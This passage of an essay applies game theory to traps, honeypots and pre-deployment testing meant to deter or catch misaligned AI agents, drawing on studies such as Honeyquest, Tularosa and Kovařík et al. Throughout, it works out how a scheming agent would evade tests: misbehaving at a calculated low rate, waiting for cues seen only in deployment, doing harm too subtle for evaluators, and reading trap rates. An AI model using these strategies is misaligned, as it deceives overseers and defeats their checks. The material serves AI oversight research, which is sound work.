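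The models attacked traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human participants. They were also better at finding the real weaknesses (77.6% compared with 44%). When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it attacked anyway in 73.4% of cases and avoided the trap in only 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and attacked 68%. Across the 21 models, there was practically no correlation between recognising traps and avoiding them.

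The models' task was to choose targets, and marking a trap carried no penalty, so this result is weak evidence about evaluation awareness or how well traps work. In the break-even formula, L is 0, so the break-even rate is 100%. A model that is 98% sure a file is a trap should still mark it, because it might be wrong about the file and loses nothing if it is right. In the running example, where an agent loses a lot by being caught, the same model should leave alone any file it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being a trap. The questionnaire results therefore don't show whether a model ignored its suspicions or correctly judged them irrelevant.

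The models could also mark several lines at once, so marking a trap didn't stop them from marking a real weakness too. This may explain why putting a trap beside a real weakness reduced human attacks on the weakness by 22% but had no significant effect on the models, which marked both.

The 73.4% figure may also include some failures of recognition. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as decoys and then attacked a third, which was a trap it had not noticed. If the researchers counted cases like this as taking a recognised trap, the gap between recognition and action is smaller than reported.

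*Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) summarises the study and points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt, with no tools, memory or further steps. The study's results also conflict with an experiment in which warning AI attackers about decoys made them less successful. A useful follow-up would let agents attack a live system and end the session when they touched a trap. If models still took traps they had identified, this would show a real gap between recognising traps and avoiding them.

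Horizon3.ai advises defenders to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere. This is reasonable against a criminal's hacking agent, which its owner can restart with little loss. It is poor advice against a misaligned agent inside an AI company, which might lose its access or its goals if caught.

There are still few results from live agents. Before the sessions in which a small model nearly always used a planted key, Ghifiardi tried a larger model. It found a genuine leaked key, exported the records in six requests and never looked at the traps, which were a planted backup file and a fake internal service. Counting those traps as recognised and avoided would therefore have been a mistake.

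*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) presents traps designed specifically for AI attackers. The traps exploit weaknesses of language models, such as biases and limited memory, to make an agent reveal itself or to keep it busy in loops. They may work well on current hacking agents but could stop working when a new model lacks the weakness. A trap that exploits a model's confusion also gives little evidence of whether the model would have misbehaved knowingly.

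### Testing a set of traps before relying on it

A defender can combine these methods to test its own traps. It should start by collecting real opportunities that match the traps in kind and seriousness, such as sessions where an agent had real access to monitoring code. The same model should appear in both the real sessions and the traps, so that its style doesn't reveal which are which. The defender should also keep both sets from the people who build the traps, who might otherwise tune the traps to this comparison.

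The defender should next ask several models, including the one the traps are meant for, to rate each item separately. Models differ in what makes them suspicious, so a trap that fools one may not fool another. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mistake harmful real requests for tests. The defender should try several questions on one part of the data, choose the best one for each model, and calculate the AUROC on the rest. It should also give the models some pairs in which both items are real, to see which kinds of real work they mistake for traps.

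Small samples can make traps look harder to recognise than they are. With 50 traps and 50 real opportunities, an AUROC of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the true figure could be 0.61. With 200 of each, the margin is about 0.06.

The defender can then use the ratings to calculate how many traps it needs. Suppose the best judge flags 60% of the traps and 30% of the real opportunities. Then λ from the previous section is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and the defender in the running example needs 44 traps instead of 25. But an adaptive agent can be more selective and act only on the items that look safest. If that group contains only 5% of the traps but 20% of the real opportunities, its λ is 0.25 and the defender needs 100 traps. The defender should calculate λ at several cutoffs and plan for the lowest value, ignoring groups so small that one or two items would change the answer.

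Ratings measure only what the agent can do when asked, so the defender should also run the agent on the traps and on matching real tasks without mentioning tests. For each trap, it should record whether the agent came across it, whether the agent voiced suspicion, and what the agent did. The rate of suspicion on real tasks is the baseline, since an agent that suspects 15% of the traps and 15% of the real tasks is not distinguishing between them. If the defender has access to the agent's internals, it can also compare internal activity on the two sets, which doesn't depend on the agent answering honestly.

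To measure whether suspicion changes behaviour, the defender can give an agent a conflicting goal, as AutoHoney did, and run it on the same traps with and without a note saying that they are tests. The agent needs something to lose by taking a trap, such as a longer task that ends when it does, because the lack of any such loss is the main weakness of the Honeyquest results.

These runs show how close a current model comes to being an adaptive agent. The defender shouldn't use them to justify setting fewer traps to deter an adaptive agent, because such an agent always asks whether something is a trap and acts on the answer. To decide how many traps to set, the defender should use ratings from the strongest judge available, and repeat them whenever a stronger one appears.

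## Choosing how many tests to run before deployment

In the running example, the agent loses 40 when the defender catches it. Before deployment, the defender may have no such penalty to impose. If the agent misbehaves in a test, the defender can only refuse to deploy it, so a misaligned agent risks only what it hoped to gain from deployment. The defender has to decide how many tests the agent must pass before it is deployed.

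Choosing how many tests to run is a statistical problem for ordinary faults, which don't depend on whether anyone is testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop. The developer runs the system on tasks drawn from its expected use. After each run, they calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure, and they stop once the bound is low enough. The bound remains valid even though the developer checks it after every run. On records of real coding agents, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the bound down to 10% with 95% confidence.

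This works only if the system fails as often in tests as in use. Tests can come close to that for many kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between misbehaviour rates in simulated deployment and rates after release. But a misaligned agent that can recognise tests could misbehave only in use, and then no number of tests would reveal the problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars evaded emissions tests this way, with software that detected a test and temporarily cut emissions.

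### Tests the agent cannot tell from real use

A player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it used to know. The relevant kind here is absentmindedness, which *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as being unable to tell whether one has faced the same decision before. People can't forget on demand, but separate instances of a language model can each hold private information and then discard it (*Conditional Recall*, 2025). A defender can start every test and every real task from the same copy of the model, with no memory of earlier runs. If the tests also look like real work, the agent can't tell which run it is in.

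Such an agent can only choose one probability of misbehaving and use it in every run, so it can't plan to behave for the first 1,000 runs and misbehave afterwards. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík and colleagues work out the best probability for a misaligned coding assistant that wants to put security flaws into code. In their example, the developer runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if none turns up a flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times.

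Let N be the number of tests and d the probability of misbehaving in any run. Each harmful use is worth 1 to the agent, each obedient use is worth u, and refusal is worth 0. The agent's expected payoff is its chance of passing every test multiplied by what it can expect from deployment:

(1 − d)ᴺ × [d + (1 − d) × u] × 10,000.

A higher d makes deployment more rewarding but less likely. At the best value of d, a small increase would raise the payoff from deployment by the same percentage as it lowered the chance of passing, so

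(1 − u) / [d + (1 − d) × u] = N / (1 − d).

Solving for d gives

d = 1 − N / [(N + 1) × (1 − u)].

If the formula gives a negative number, the agent's best choice is never to misbehave.

Suppose first that u is 0, so the agent doesn't care whether it serves obediently or is refused. Then d is 1/(N + 1), or about 1 in 1,000. The agent passes all the tests with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it passes, it then commits about 10 harmful acts in 10,000 uses.

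In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a developer starts with a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. After 1,000 clean tests, that chance falls only to 27% if the developer accounts for the agent's strategy. A developer who ignored that strategy and assumed that a misaligned assistant would misbehave in a fixed 1% of runs would put the chance below 1 in 20,000.

Passing every test still limits how much harm to expect from the agent. An agent that misbehaved in 0.3% of runs would have only a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, whatever its motives. So as long as the agent can't tell tests from real use, passing is better evidence that it will rarely misbehave than that it is aligned.

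### How much the agent values obedient service

The result changes sharply when u moves slightly above or below 0. The table gives the agent's chance of passing every test and, in brackets, the number of harmful acts it would then commit in 10,000 uses.

| Value of an obedient use (u) | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 35% (999) | 14% (197) | 0.002% (109) |
| 0 | 39% (909) | 37% (99) | 37% (10) |
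| 0.01 | 43% (817) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

When u is negative, obedient service works against the agent's goals. An assistant that objects to the safety research it is helping with might be in this position. With u at −0.01, it has to misbehave in about 1% of uses to break even on deployment. Misbehaving less often to avoid detection would leave it worse off than not being deployed, so enough tests will almost surely catch it.

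When u is 0, the agent misbehaves less as the number of tests grows, so its chance of passing stays near 37%. Running ten times as many tests reduces the harm to about a tenth, but it doesn't make the defender more likely to find out that the agent is misaligned.

When u is above 1/(N + 1), the agent never misbehaves in this model. At u = 0.01, obeying for its whole lifetime is worth 100 to the agent, more than the expected value of any plan that risks refusal. The agent passes every test and does no harm, and the defender never learns what its goals are.

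The defender won't know u, but in this model more tests still help, because harm decreases along every row of the table.

Tests usually cover several kinds of task. Tewolde and colleagues note that an agent may always behave well on one kind so that it can misbehave on another once deployed. Suppose half of the assistant's uses involve security code, where a harmful act is worth 10 to the agent, and half involve web pages, where one is worth 1. Behaving well is worth 0 in both. With 500 tests of each kind, the agent's best plan is to behave well on every web-page task and misbehave on one security task in 501, so the web-page tests achieve nothing. If the defender instead runs 909 security tests and 91 web-page tests, the expected number of harmful acts on security code falls from about 10 to between 5 and 6. The defender should therefore concentrate tests where the agent has most to gain,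 as with coverage in a security game.

More complicated testing plans have no simple formula, but a defender can still estimate the agent's best reply by computer. Tewolde and colleagues generated testing problems with a random number of tests, several kinds of task and several rounds of deployment. One of their algorithms solved a problem with about 4 million possible situations in seven minutes, while a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer could not finish problems with many more than 100,000 situations. The faster algorithms can return a plan that isn't the agent's best, so a defender relying on them might underestimate the agent.

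### Choosing between screening and discipline

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) also includes the defender's payoffs. In its game, the agent takes N tests and, if the defender deploys it, does one real task of the same kind. The defender gets G if the agent does the real task well and −1 if it does it badly. A misaligned agent gets R for doing it badly and −1 for doing it well, which corresponds to u = −1/R. Both sides get 0 if the defender doesn't deploy the agent.

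Suppose the defender deploys the agent only if it behaves in every test. The misaligned agent's best reply is to behave in each run with probability

N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1).

With R = 1 and 10 tests, the agent behaves on each test with probability 10/11 × 1/2 = 5/11, or about 45%. It passes all 10 with probability (5/11)¹⁰, or about 0.04%. With a single test, it would behave, and therefore pass, 25% of the time. Extra tests give the agent a reason to behave more often, but its chance of passing still falls because its probability of behaving on each test never rises above one half.

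The defender can sometimes do better by deploying a misaligned agent than by refusing it. If a deployed agent behaves with probability p, the defender's expected payoff is p × G − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(G + 1). The agent gains from deployment only when p is below R/(R + 1). Both can gain only if the first limit is lower than the second, which requires R > 1/G. Chen and colleagues say that disciplining is best when this condition holds and that screening is best otherwise.

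When R and G are both 1, no rate of good behavior benefits both the defender and the agent, so the defender should screen. If G is 4 instead, the defender gains from deploying any agent that behaves more than a fifth of the time, and the agent will accept behaving up to half of the time. The defender should then stop demanding a perfect record and commit to deploying any agent that behaves in at least, say, 49% of a long series of tests. The agent's best reply is to behave slightly more often than that, so it almost always passes, and the defender gets nearly 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 from deploying it.

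Chen and colleagues' first proposition is that a defender that can commit to a strategy and run enough tests can get as close as it likes to its best possible payoff, in both the screening and disciplining cases. The screening case usually applies to the agents that most worry AI developers. If the defender would lose 100 times as much from a single act of sabotage as it gains from the task, G is 0.01, and disciplining is best only if the agent's gain from a harmful act is more than 100 times its loss from an obedient one.

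The agent's payoffs also depend on what it expects to happen if it fails the tests. Chen and colleagues mention that an agent may be harder to discipline if it thinks a later model with similar goals could be deployed in its place. It then loses less if it is not deployed, so it has less reason to behave. The same belief makes the agent easier to screen, because it will take more risks in the tests.

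### What fails without commitment

The paper's second proposition drops the assumption that the defender can fix its policy in advance. The defender loses nothing from this when screening is its best policy. After enough tests, it wants to deploy an agent with a perfect record and refuse any other, so it has no reason to depart from that policy.

Testing does not make a misaligned agent behave often enough to be worth deploying. If it did, the defender would deploy the agent whatever the test results, and the agent would then have no reason to behave. In equilibrium, the agent behaves just often enough that deploying it is worth exactly 0 to the defender, which is a fifth of the time when G is 4. The defender therefore does no better than if it refused every misaligned agent.

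The fourth proposition is that a random number of tests can replace imperfect recall if the defender can commit. Suppose the agent remembers every earlier run, but the defender secretly draws a number of tests from 0 to 10, each equally likely, and deploys the agent on the next run if it has behaved so far. With R = 1, the agent's best reply is to misbehave on the first run, which is real with probability 1/11. The second run is just as likely to be real, but if the agent waits for it, it risks doing the real task well on the first. The defender therefore catches the agent 10 times in 11. This is much weaker than 10 tests with imperfect recall. To bring the agent's chance of deployment down to the same 0.04%, the defender would have to raise the maximum number of tests to about 2,650.

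To get the agent to behave well instead, the defender makes deployment more likely in later runs. Suppose the first, second and third runs are real with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. An agent with R = 1 then has an expected value of 1/7 whichever run it first misbehaves in. If the third run is made slightly more likely to be real, the agent behaves in the first two. It then does the real task well about 3/7 of the time, and this share approaches one half as the number of possible runs grows.

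The fifth proposition is that random testing is worthless if the agent remembers and the defender can't commit. The agent knows that the last possible run must be real, so a misaligned agent will misbehave there. If it has waited for that run, it has behaved exactly like an aligned agent until then, so the defender learns nothing from its clean record. Without commitment, the defender may also refuse to deploy earlier. In the example with 0 to 10 tests, the draw sometimes requires deployment with no tests, and a defender that thinks the agent is probably misaligned won't go through with it. An agent that foresees this won't believe the early runs could be real. The defender ends up deciding based only on its initial beliefs.

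The table gives the highest payoff the defender can reach or approach with many tests when R is 1 and the agent has a 50% chance of being misaligned.

| Method | Screening is best (G = 1) | Disciplining is best (G = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect recall, with commitment | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Imperfect recall, without commitment | 0.5 | 2 |
| Random number of tests, with commitment | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Random number of tests, without commitment | 0 | 1.5 |

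Random testing also requires more commitment from the defender, which must be willing to deploy an agent it has barely tested. Under imperfect recall, commitment matters only for discipline, where the defender must refuse to deploy some agents even though it would gain from deploying them.

### Clues about which run is real

These results assume that the agent can't distinguish tests from real use, but models often can, as the previous section showed. Suppose the agent sees a cue like the one in the section on realism, which appears in 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks. With R = 1 and 10 tests, the agent's best reply is to behave when it sees the cue and misbehave when it doesn't. Its chance of passing rises from 0.04% to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The defender would need about 52 tests to bring it back to 0.04%.

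Extra tests still work here because the agent sometimes fails to see the clue in a test. Chen and colleagues' third proposition generalises this. If every clue the agent might see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability, enough tests will catch the agent almost surely, however informative the clues are. An agent with a negative u can't behave well after every clue, because deployment would then be worth less to it than refusal. It must therefore misbehave often after at least one clue, and that clue will appear repeatedly if there are enough tests.

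The defender may need to run a very large number of tests. If the agent misbehaves only after seeing a clue that appears in one test in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't see the clue in 1,000 tests. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests.

The proposition no longer applies if some clue appears only in deployment. Suppose u is 0 and 1% of the coding assistant's real tasks, but none of its tests, contain proof that they are real. The assistant can then misbehave only when it has proof. It passes every test and then commits about 100 harmful acts, ten times as many as when it had no clues. Running more tests doesn't prevent this, and it makes the agent willing to wait for rarer proof, because waiting becomes its best plan once the share of real tasks containing proof reaches 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, that share is one real task in 1,001.

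An agent that dislikes obedient service can't as easily wait for proof that a task is real, because it has to serve well on every real task that lacks such proof. Chen and colleagues show that tests still screen out such an agent if the share of real tasks with proof is below 1/(R + 1), which is one half when R is 1. If the share is 40%, and nothing in a test reveals that it is a test, the agent passes 10 tests 6% of the time and 100 tests almost never. If the share is 60%, the agent behaves perfectly in any series of four or more tests.

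Clues that appear only in tests are harmful in a different way, because they reduce the number of tests that can catch the agent. Suppose 99% of the coding assistant's 1,000 tests contain proof that they are tests, and nothing identifies real tasks. The agent behaves whenever it sees the proof, so only about 10 tests can catch it. If it misbehaves in about 10% of the runs without proof, it still passes 37% of the time, but commits about 1,000 harmful acts in deployment instead of 10. A defender should therefore count only the tests that the agent can't recognise. Replacing 90 recognisable tests with convincing ones would reduce the harm more than adding thousands of recognisable ones.

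When a clue appears only in deployment, the defender can try to reproduce it in some of the tests, or restrict the real tasks to ones that the tests can match. If neither is possible, the defender needs protection that doesn't depend on testing. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies one alternative, in which the designer structures the AI's information and discretion to limit the harm a misaligned AI can do, without trying to detect misalignment.

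### Harm that evaluators cannot recognise

So far, we have assumed that evaluators recognise every harmful act in a test. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, pretending, in which the agent does whatever best serves its goals without any risk of detection, such as writing code with a weakness too subtle for the evaluators to notice. A misaligned agent gains more from pretending than from obeying, and evaluators can't tell the two apart, so the agent never obeys.

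The earlier formula still applies, with the value of pretending in place of u. If pretending is worth more than 1/(N + 1), the agent pretends in every run and never misbehaves openly. With 1,000 tests, hidden harm worth a hundredth of an open act is well above this threshold. The agent then passes every test and does hidden harm in all 10,000 uses, for a total payoff of 100. Without the option to pretend, and with u at 0, it could expect only about 3.7. The same condition made the agent harmless in the earlier table, but here it ensures that the agent does harm in every use. Adding tests makes this outcome more likely because it lowers the threshold.

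Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the simple model that enough tests can make the harm from a misaligned AI arbitrarily small. They also point out that aligned systems make mistakes, so a failed test is weaker evidence of misalignment. If an aligned coding assistant accidentally writes a vulnerability in one run in 1,000, it passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, as often as the misaligned agent with u at 0. The defender then can't use the test results to determine which of the two it has, unless it can distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

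Better checking helps with failures that evaluators could recognise on close inspection. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their stopping rule to an unreliable automated judge whose verdicts the developer sometimes checks against a reliable judge's. In their coding experiment, this cut the reliable verdicts needed from about 3,000 to about 900 but raised the sessions needed from about 3,000 to about 9,000. The method requires every real failure to have some chance of receiving a reliable verdict, which is impossible if even the most careful reviewer would approve the agent's faulty code.

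The choice of tasks therefore matters as much as the number of tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that their scheme suits tasks that a defender can simulate and evaluate well, such as proving a mathematical conjecture. Long projects are harder to simulate and evaluate, but they may be the tasks for which an AI agent is most valuable.

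## Deciding what to tell the agent about the traps

In most of the calculations so far, the agent knows the trap rate, whether or not anyone told it. A real defender has some control over what the agent knows, since it can announce the rate, keep it secret, misstate it, or attach warnings to particular opportunities.

A defender that wants to disclose something about its traps should publish the rate, but not which opportunities are traps or how they are built. In the running example, where the agent gains 10 from unnoticed misuse and loses 40 if the defender catches it, 26 traps among 100 real opportunities deter an agent that knows only the rate. An agent with a list of the traps would avoid those 26 and misuse all 100 real opportunities. Revealing how the traps are built is also risky, because anything that helps the agent recognise a trap raises the number the defender needs.

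### What commitment is worth

An announcement deters an adaptive agent only if the defender is bound by it. An example in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) can be read as an inspection in which checking lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and passing a check raises the agent's by 1. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Agent misbehaves | Agent behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Defender does not check | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
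| Defender checks | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the defender does better by not checking, whatever the agent does. The agent knows this and misbehaves, so the defender gets 1. If the defender commits to checking every time, the agent behaves and the defender gets 2. If it commits to checking 51% of the time, behaving is still slightly better for the agent, and the defender gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Conitzer points out that merely stating a plan to check achieves nothing, because the defender would still gain 1 by backing out and the agent would expect that.

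Checking at random no longer helps if the agent can see before it acts whether it will be checked. It then misbehaves whenever there is no check, and the defender's average falls from 2.49 to 1.51.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that a player who can commit does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at once. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, find that commitment is not always in an enforcer's interest, but they compare it with moving second, after seeing how much misconduct there is. A defender that needs tripwires to discover misconduct usually can't do that.

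The announced rate also needs a margin. At exactly 50% checks, the agent in the example is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving, and if it misbehaves the defender gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if the payoffs are drawn at random and the leader's best commitment involves randomising, the follower (here, the agent) almost surely has another best reply that leaves the leader (the defender) worse off. They add that when the leader is close to such a tie, a follower willing to give up a little payoff can do similar damage. At 51% checks, misbehaving lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.02, so a small error by either side could undo the deterrence.

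### When the defender doesn't know what the agent has seen

A defender may not know whether the agent has learned the defender's strategy. If it has, the defender should choose the best strategy to commit to. If it hasn't, the two sides are in effect choosing at the same time, and the defender should play an equilibrium strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2014) proves that in many security games the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it in either case.

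The proof assumes that the attacker attacks only one target, and that any unit of protection that can cover a group of targets can also cover only some of them. Under these conditions, both problems have the same solution, which is to keep the attacker's best expected payoff as low as possible. The earlier example of one reviewer and three systems meets both conditions, so the split of 56%, 39% and 5% is right whether or not the agent knows it.

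Air marshals break the second condition because they have to fly complete tours. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single unit must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender would welcome an attack on target 1 but wants to avoid one on target 2. If the attacker can see the strategy, the defender covers the first pair only half the time, which makes target 1 just attractive enough to draw the attack and gives the defender a payoff of 9.5. If the attacker can't see it, the defender can't steer the attack this way and always covers the first pair. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

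Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. In fewer than 6% of games with a single attack, the best strategy to announce was not an equilibrium strategy. This happened much more often with two or three simultaneous attacks.

Simultaneous attacks are a concern with AI because many copies of an agent can work at once. In another of the paper's examples, the attacker hits two of three targets, and the defender can protect only one. An attack on the first target does the defender great harm even if that target is covered. A defender whose strategy is observed covers the first target two-thirds of the time, which is enough to send both attacks elsewhere, and gets −5. A defender whose strategy is unobserved can't influence where the attacks go, so it leaves the first target uncovered because protection there would do little good, and gets −12.5.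 If it used the observed strategy anyway, it would get about −12.8. In this game, a defender unsure whether the agent knows its strategy should therefore assume that it does, since being wrong loses only about 0.3.

Kim and colleagues make the same choice for AI oversight. They accept that an attacker won't see the whole auditing strategy, though it may learn parts of it, such as whose work auditors tend to recheck. They argue that a strategy designed for an attacker that sees everything should also hold up against one that sees less.

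The defender also has a reason to make sure the agent sees the strategy, because an agent that knows the rate needs only its own payoffs to work out its best reply. If the rate is hidden, the agent has to infer it from the defender's payoffs, which it may misjudge. In the experiment described earlier, people were poor at inferring hidden detection rates.

### Secrecy

Korzhyk and colleagues cite Zhuang and Bier (2010) on why a defender might prefer secrecy or deception to honest disclosure. One reason for secrecy is that a weak defender can benefit from looking like a strong one.

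For a single attempt, an agent that doesn't know the trap rate acts on the average of the rates it considers possible. If it thinks 5% and 40% are equally likely, it acts as if the rate were 22.5%. That is above the break-even rate of 20%, so the agent behaves. A defender whose true rate is 5% therefore deters the agent, but would lose that deterrence by disclosing the rate.

This may not last, because defenders with high rates have a reason to reveal them. An agent with more to gain might have a break-even rate of 30%. Guessing that the rate is 22.5% wouldn't deter it, but proof that the rate is 40% would. Once defenders with high rates publish proof, agents will take silence as a sign of a low rate, and secrecy will stop protecting the defenders whose rates are low.

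### Bluffing

A defender with a true trap rate of 10% could tell the agent that the rate is 25%. With 100 real opportunities, the defender would then need about 11 traps, instead of the 25 needed without the false claim. The agent doesn't have to believe the claim completely. If it thinks the rate is either 25% or 10%, it behaves as long as it gives 25% at least a two-thirds chance.

An adaptive agent is unlikely to believe a defender's claim about the traps, since every weak defender would make the same claim if it worked. Merely stating a plan has the same problem in Conitzer's example.

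If the agent discovers a bluff, the defender will also need more traps to deter it later, even with honest announcements. Suppose the agent now gives the defender's claims a one-third chance of being true and expects a trap rate of 10% if they are false. If the defender truthfully announces an increase to 25%, the agent estimates the rate at 15% and misbehaves. To deter it, the defender would have to announce a true rate of 40%, which takes 67 traps. The bluff let the defender use about 14 fewer traps, but its exposure adds about 42. Later models could also distrust the defender, because developers train them on public text that may include reports of the bluff.

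A defender that wants to catch the agent might instead understate the rate. With 30 traps, the true rate is about 23%, and an agent that knew this would behave. An agent that believes the rate is 5% misbehaves and hits a trap in about 23% of its attempts, which is more often than an informed agent ever would. The other 77% of its attempts do real harm. If the agent discovers the deception, though, it will expect the defender to hide traps and will be easier to deter.

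### Warnings on particular opportunities

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in 2011. It is the study of how one side can influence what the other side does by committing in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. The other side knows the rule and updates its beliefs correctly, so the method doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

Suppose the defender can watch only 10 of 100 real opportunities. The agent knows this, and since 10% is below its break-even rate of 20%, it misuses all 100. The defender catches it 10 times, and the other 90 acts do harm.

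Now suppose the defender puts a warning on all 10 watched opportunities and on 40 unwatched ones. Each opportunity with a warning then has a 20% chance of being watched, which is just enough to make the agent leave those 50 alone. (At exactly 20% the agent is indifferent, but putting warnings on only 39 unwatched ones would raise the chance slightly above that.) The agent knows the 50 opportunities without warnings are unwatched, so it misuses them all. Harmful acts fall from 90 to 50, with no extra monitoring.

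The share of opportunities that warnings can protect is the watched share divided by the break-even rate. At a break-even rate of 20%, a defender who watches 19 of 100 opportunities can protect 95 of them with warnings, while without warnings the agent would misuse all 100.

The method is like putting a trap's telltale cue on real opportunities, except that the defender chooses the cue. The defender must also commit to a limit on warnings, even though each extra warning on an unwatched opportunity seems to have no downside. If the defender warned on all 100 opportunities, a warning would mean only a 10% chance of being watched, and the agent would ignore it.

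The agent's total payoff is 500 with or without warnings, so the defender gains from warning only if its interests are not exactly opposed to the agent's. In the example, warnings prevent 40 harmful acts but lose the defender 10 catches, so they are worthwhile only if the defender values preventing four harmful acts more than making one catch.

A catch may be worth far more than that. If the first alarm ends the agent's access, an unwarned agent that works through the opportunities in random order commits only about eight harmful acts before the defender stops it, whereas a warned agent commits 50 without being caught. Warnings are also a mistake against an agent that needs only one success and can wait for an opportunity that carries no warning.

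Security games with signals avoid this last problem by having the attacker choose first. In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015), Haifeng Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (not the group that studied honeypot ratios) have the attacker pick a target. The defender then signals whether that target is protected, following a rule fixed in advance, and the attacker decides whether to go ahead. They give an efficient method for calculating the best coverage and signals together. They also note that without signals, a defender can protect every target almost perfectly and still suffer large losses, as in the example with 19 watched opportunities. The closest match in AI oversight is a warning that appears only after an agent has started a particular action, in a setting where many separate agents each get one chance.

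*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) also lets the leader commit to transfer utility to the other player, depending on the outcome. In the running example, a reward of 2 for behaving would lower the break-even rate from 20% to 16%.

The table compares the four policies for two defenders, one with a 10% chance of catching each attempt and one with a 25% chance.

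| Policy | True chance 10% | True chance 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Announce it | Agent always misbehaves | Agent behaves |
| Keep it secret | Agent behaves if its guess is above 20% | Agent behaves if its guess is above 20% |
| Misstate it | Agent behaves if it trusts a claim of 25% enough | Agent misbehaves if it believes a claim of 10%, and the defender catches a quarter of its attempts |
| Add warnings | Agent behaves on half of the opportunities | Agent behaves without them |

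### Telling professional hackers about decoys

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested disclosure on people. More than 130 professional red teamers (security experts whom organisations hire to attack their own systems) tried to break into a simulated network. The researchers varied both whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants about decoys.

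Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 of the participants. Each worked alone for a day on their own copy of the same network, which had 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also had 50 decoys, which responded to scans much like real machines, but attacks on them never succeeded. Two groups, one with decoys and one without, read the sentence "There may be deception on the network."

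One measure of progress was the number of alerts from attacks that used EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, on real machines. Another was the number of successful exploits that participants reported. The table gives the averages per participant.

| Group | Participants | EternalBlue alerts on real machines | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
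| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys slowed the attackers down. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Telling participants about the deception did not make the decoys less effective, and the group that faced decoys and knew about them made the least progress on several measures.

Participants who had been warned set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not, apparently because some went looking for the deception. They also aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys, but only 11 of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 in the unwarned group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this last difference as slower progress, though it could also mean that the warning helped some people avoid decoys.

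The closest test of a bluff is the group that was told about deception on a network that had none. The bluff had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there, and one said the network was "filled with deception". The researchers suspect that the simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that people might mistake for tricks.

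*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) adds that participants who believed in the deception were more likely to become frustrated and to express confusion and self-doubt. This could explain why the warning helped the defender even though it was true.

A few of the reported effects may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and left out the ones that were not significant for lack of space. The participants also had only a day, while more than half said their usual jobs lasted a week or more.

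### What this means for AI agents

The study supports telling attackers about decoys when they are going to attack anyway. It can't show whether disclosure deters attacks, because the participants' job was to attack and they lost only time by touching a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, and at that rate an agent with the running example's payoffs would have attacked none of them. Nobody told the participants what share were decoys, so the study tested a vague warning rather than an announced rate.

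Some of the effect may also depend on human psychology, and an AI agent may not lose confidence or become frustrated as people do. The results for AI described earlier are only indirect evidence. In one experiment, warnings about decoys made AI attackers less successful, which fits the Tularosa findings. In another, a hacking tool recognised far more honeypots when given clues, which is a good reason to keep construction details private.

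A direct test would keep the true trap rate fixed and tell different groups of agents that it was 5%, 15% or 30%, or tell them nothing. As in the tests of suspicion described earlier, the agents would need a conflicting goal and something to lose. If they believed the claim and adapted to it, misconduct would drop sharply once the stated rate passed their break-even rate. If misconduct fell by the same amount at every stated rate, they would probably be reacting to the mention of traps rather than to the number.

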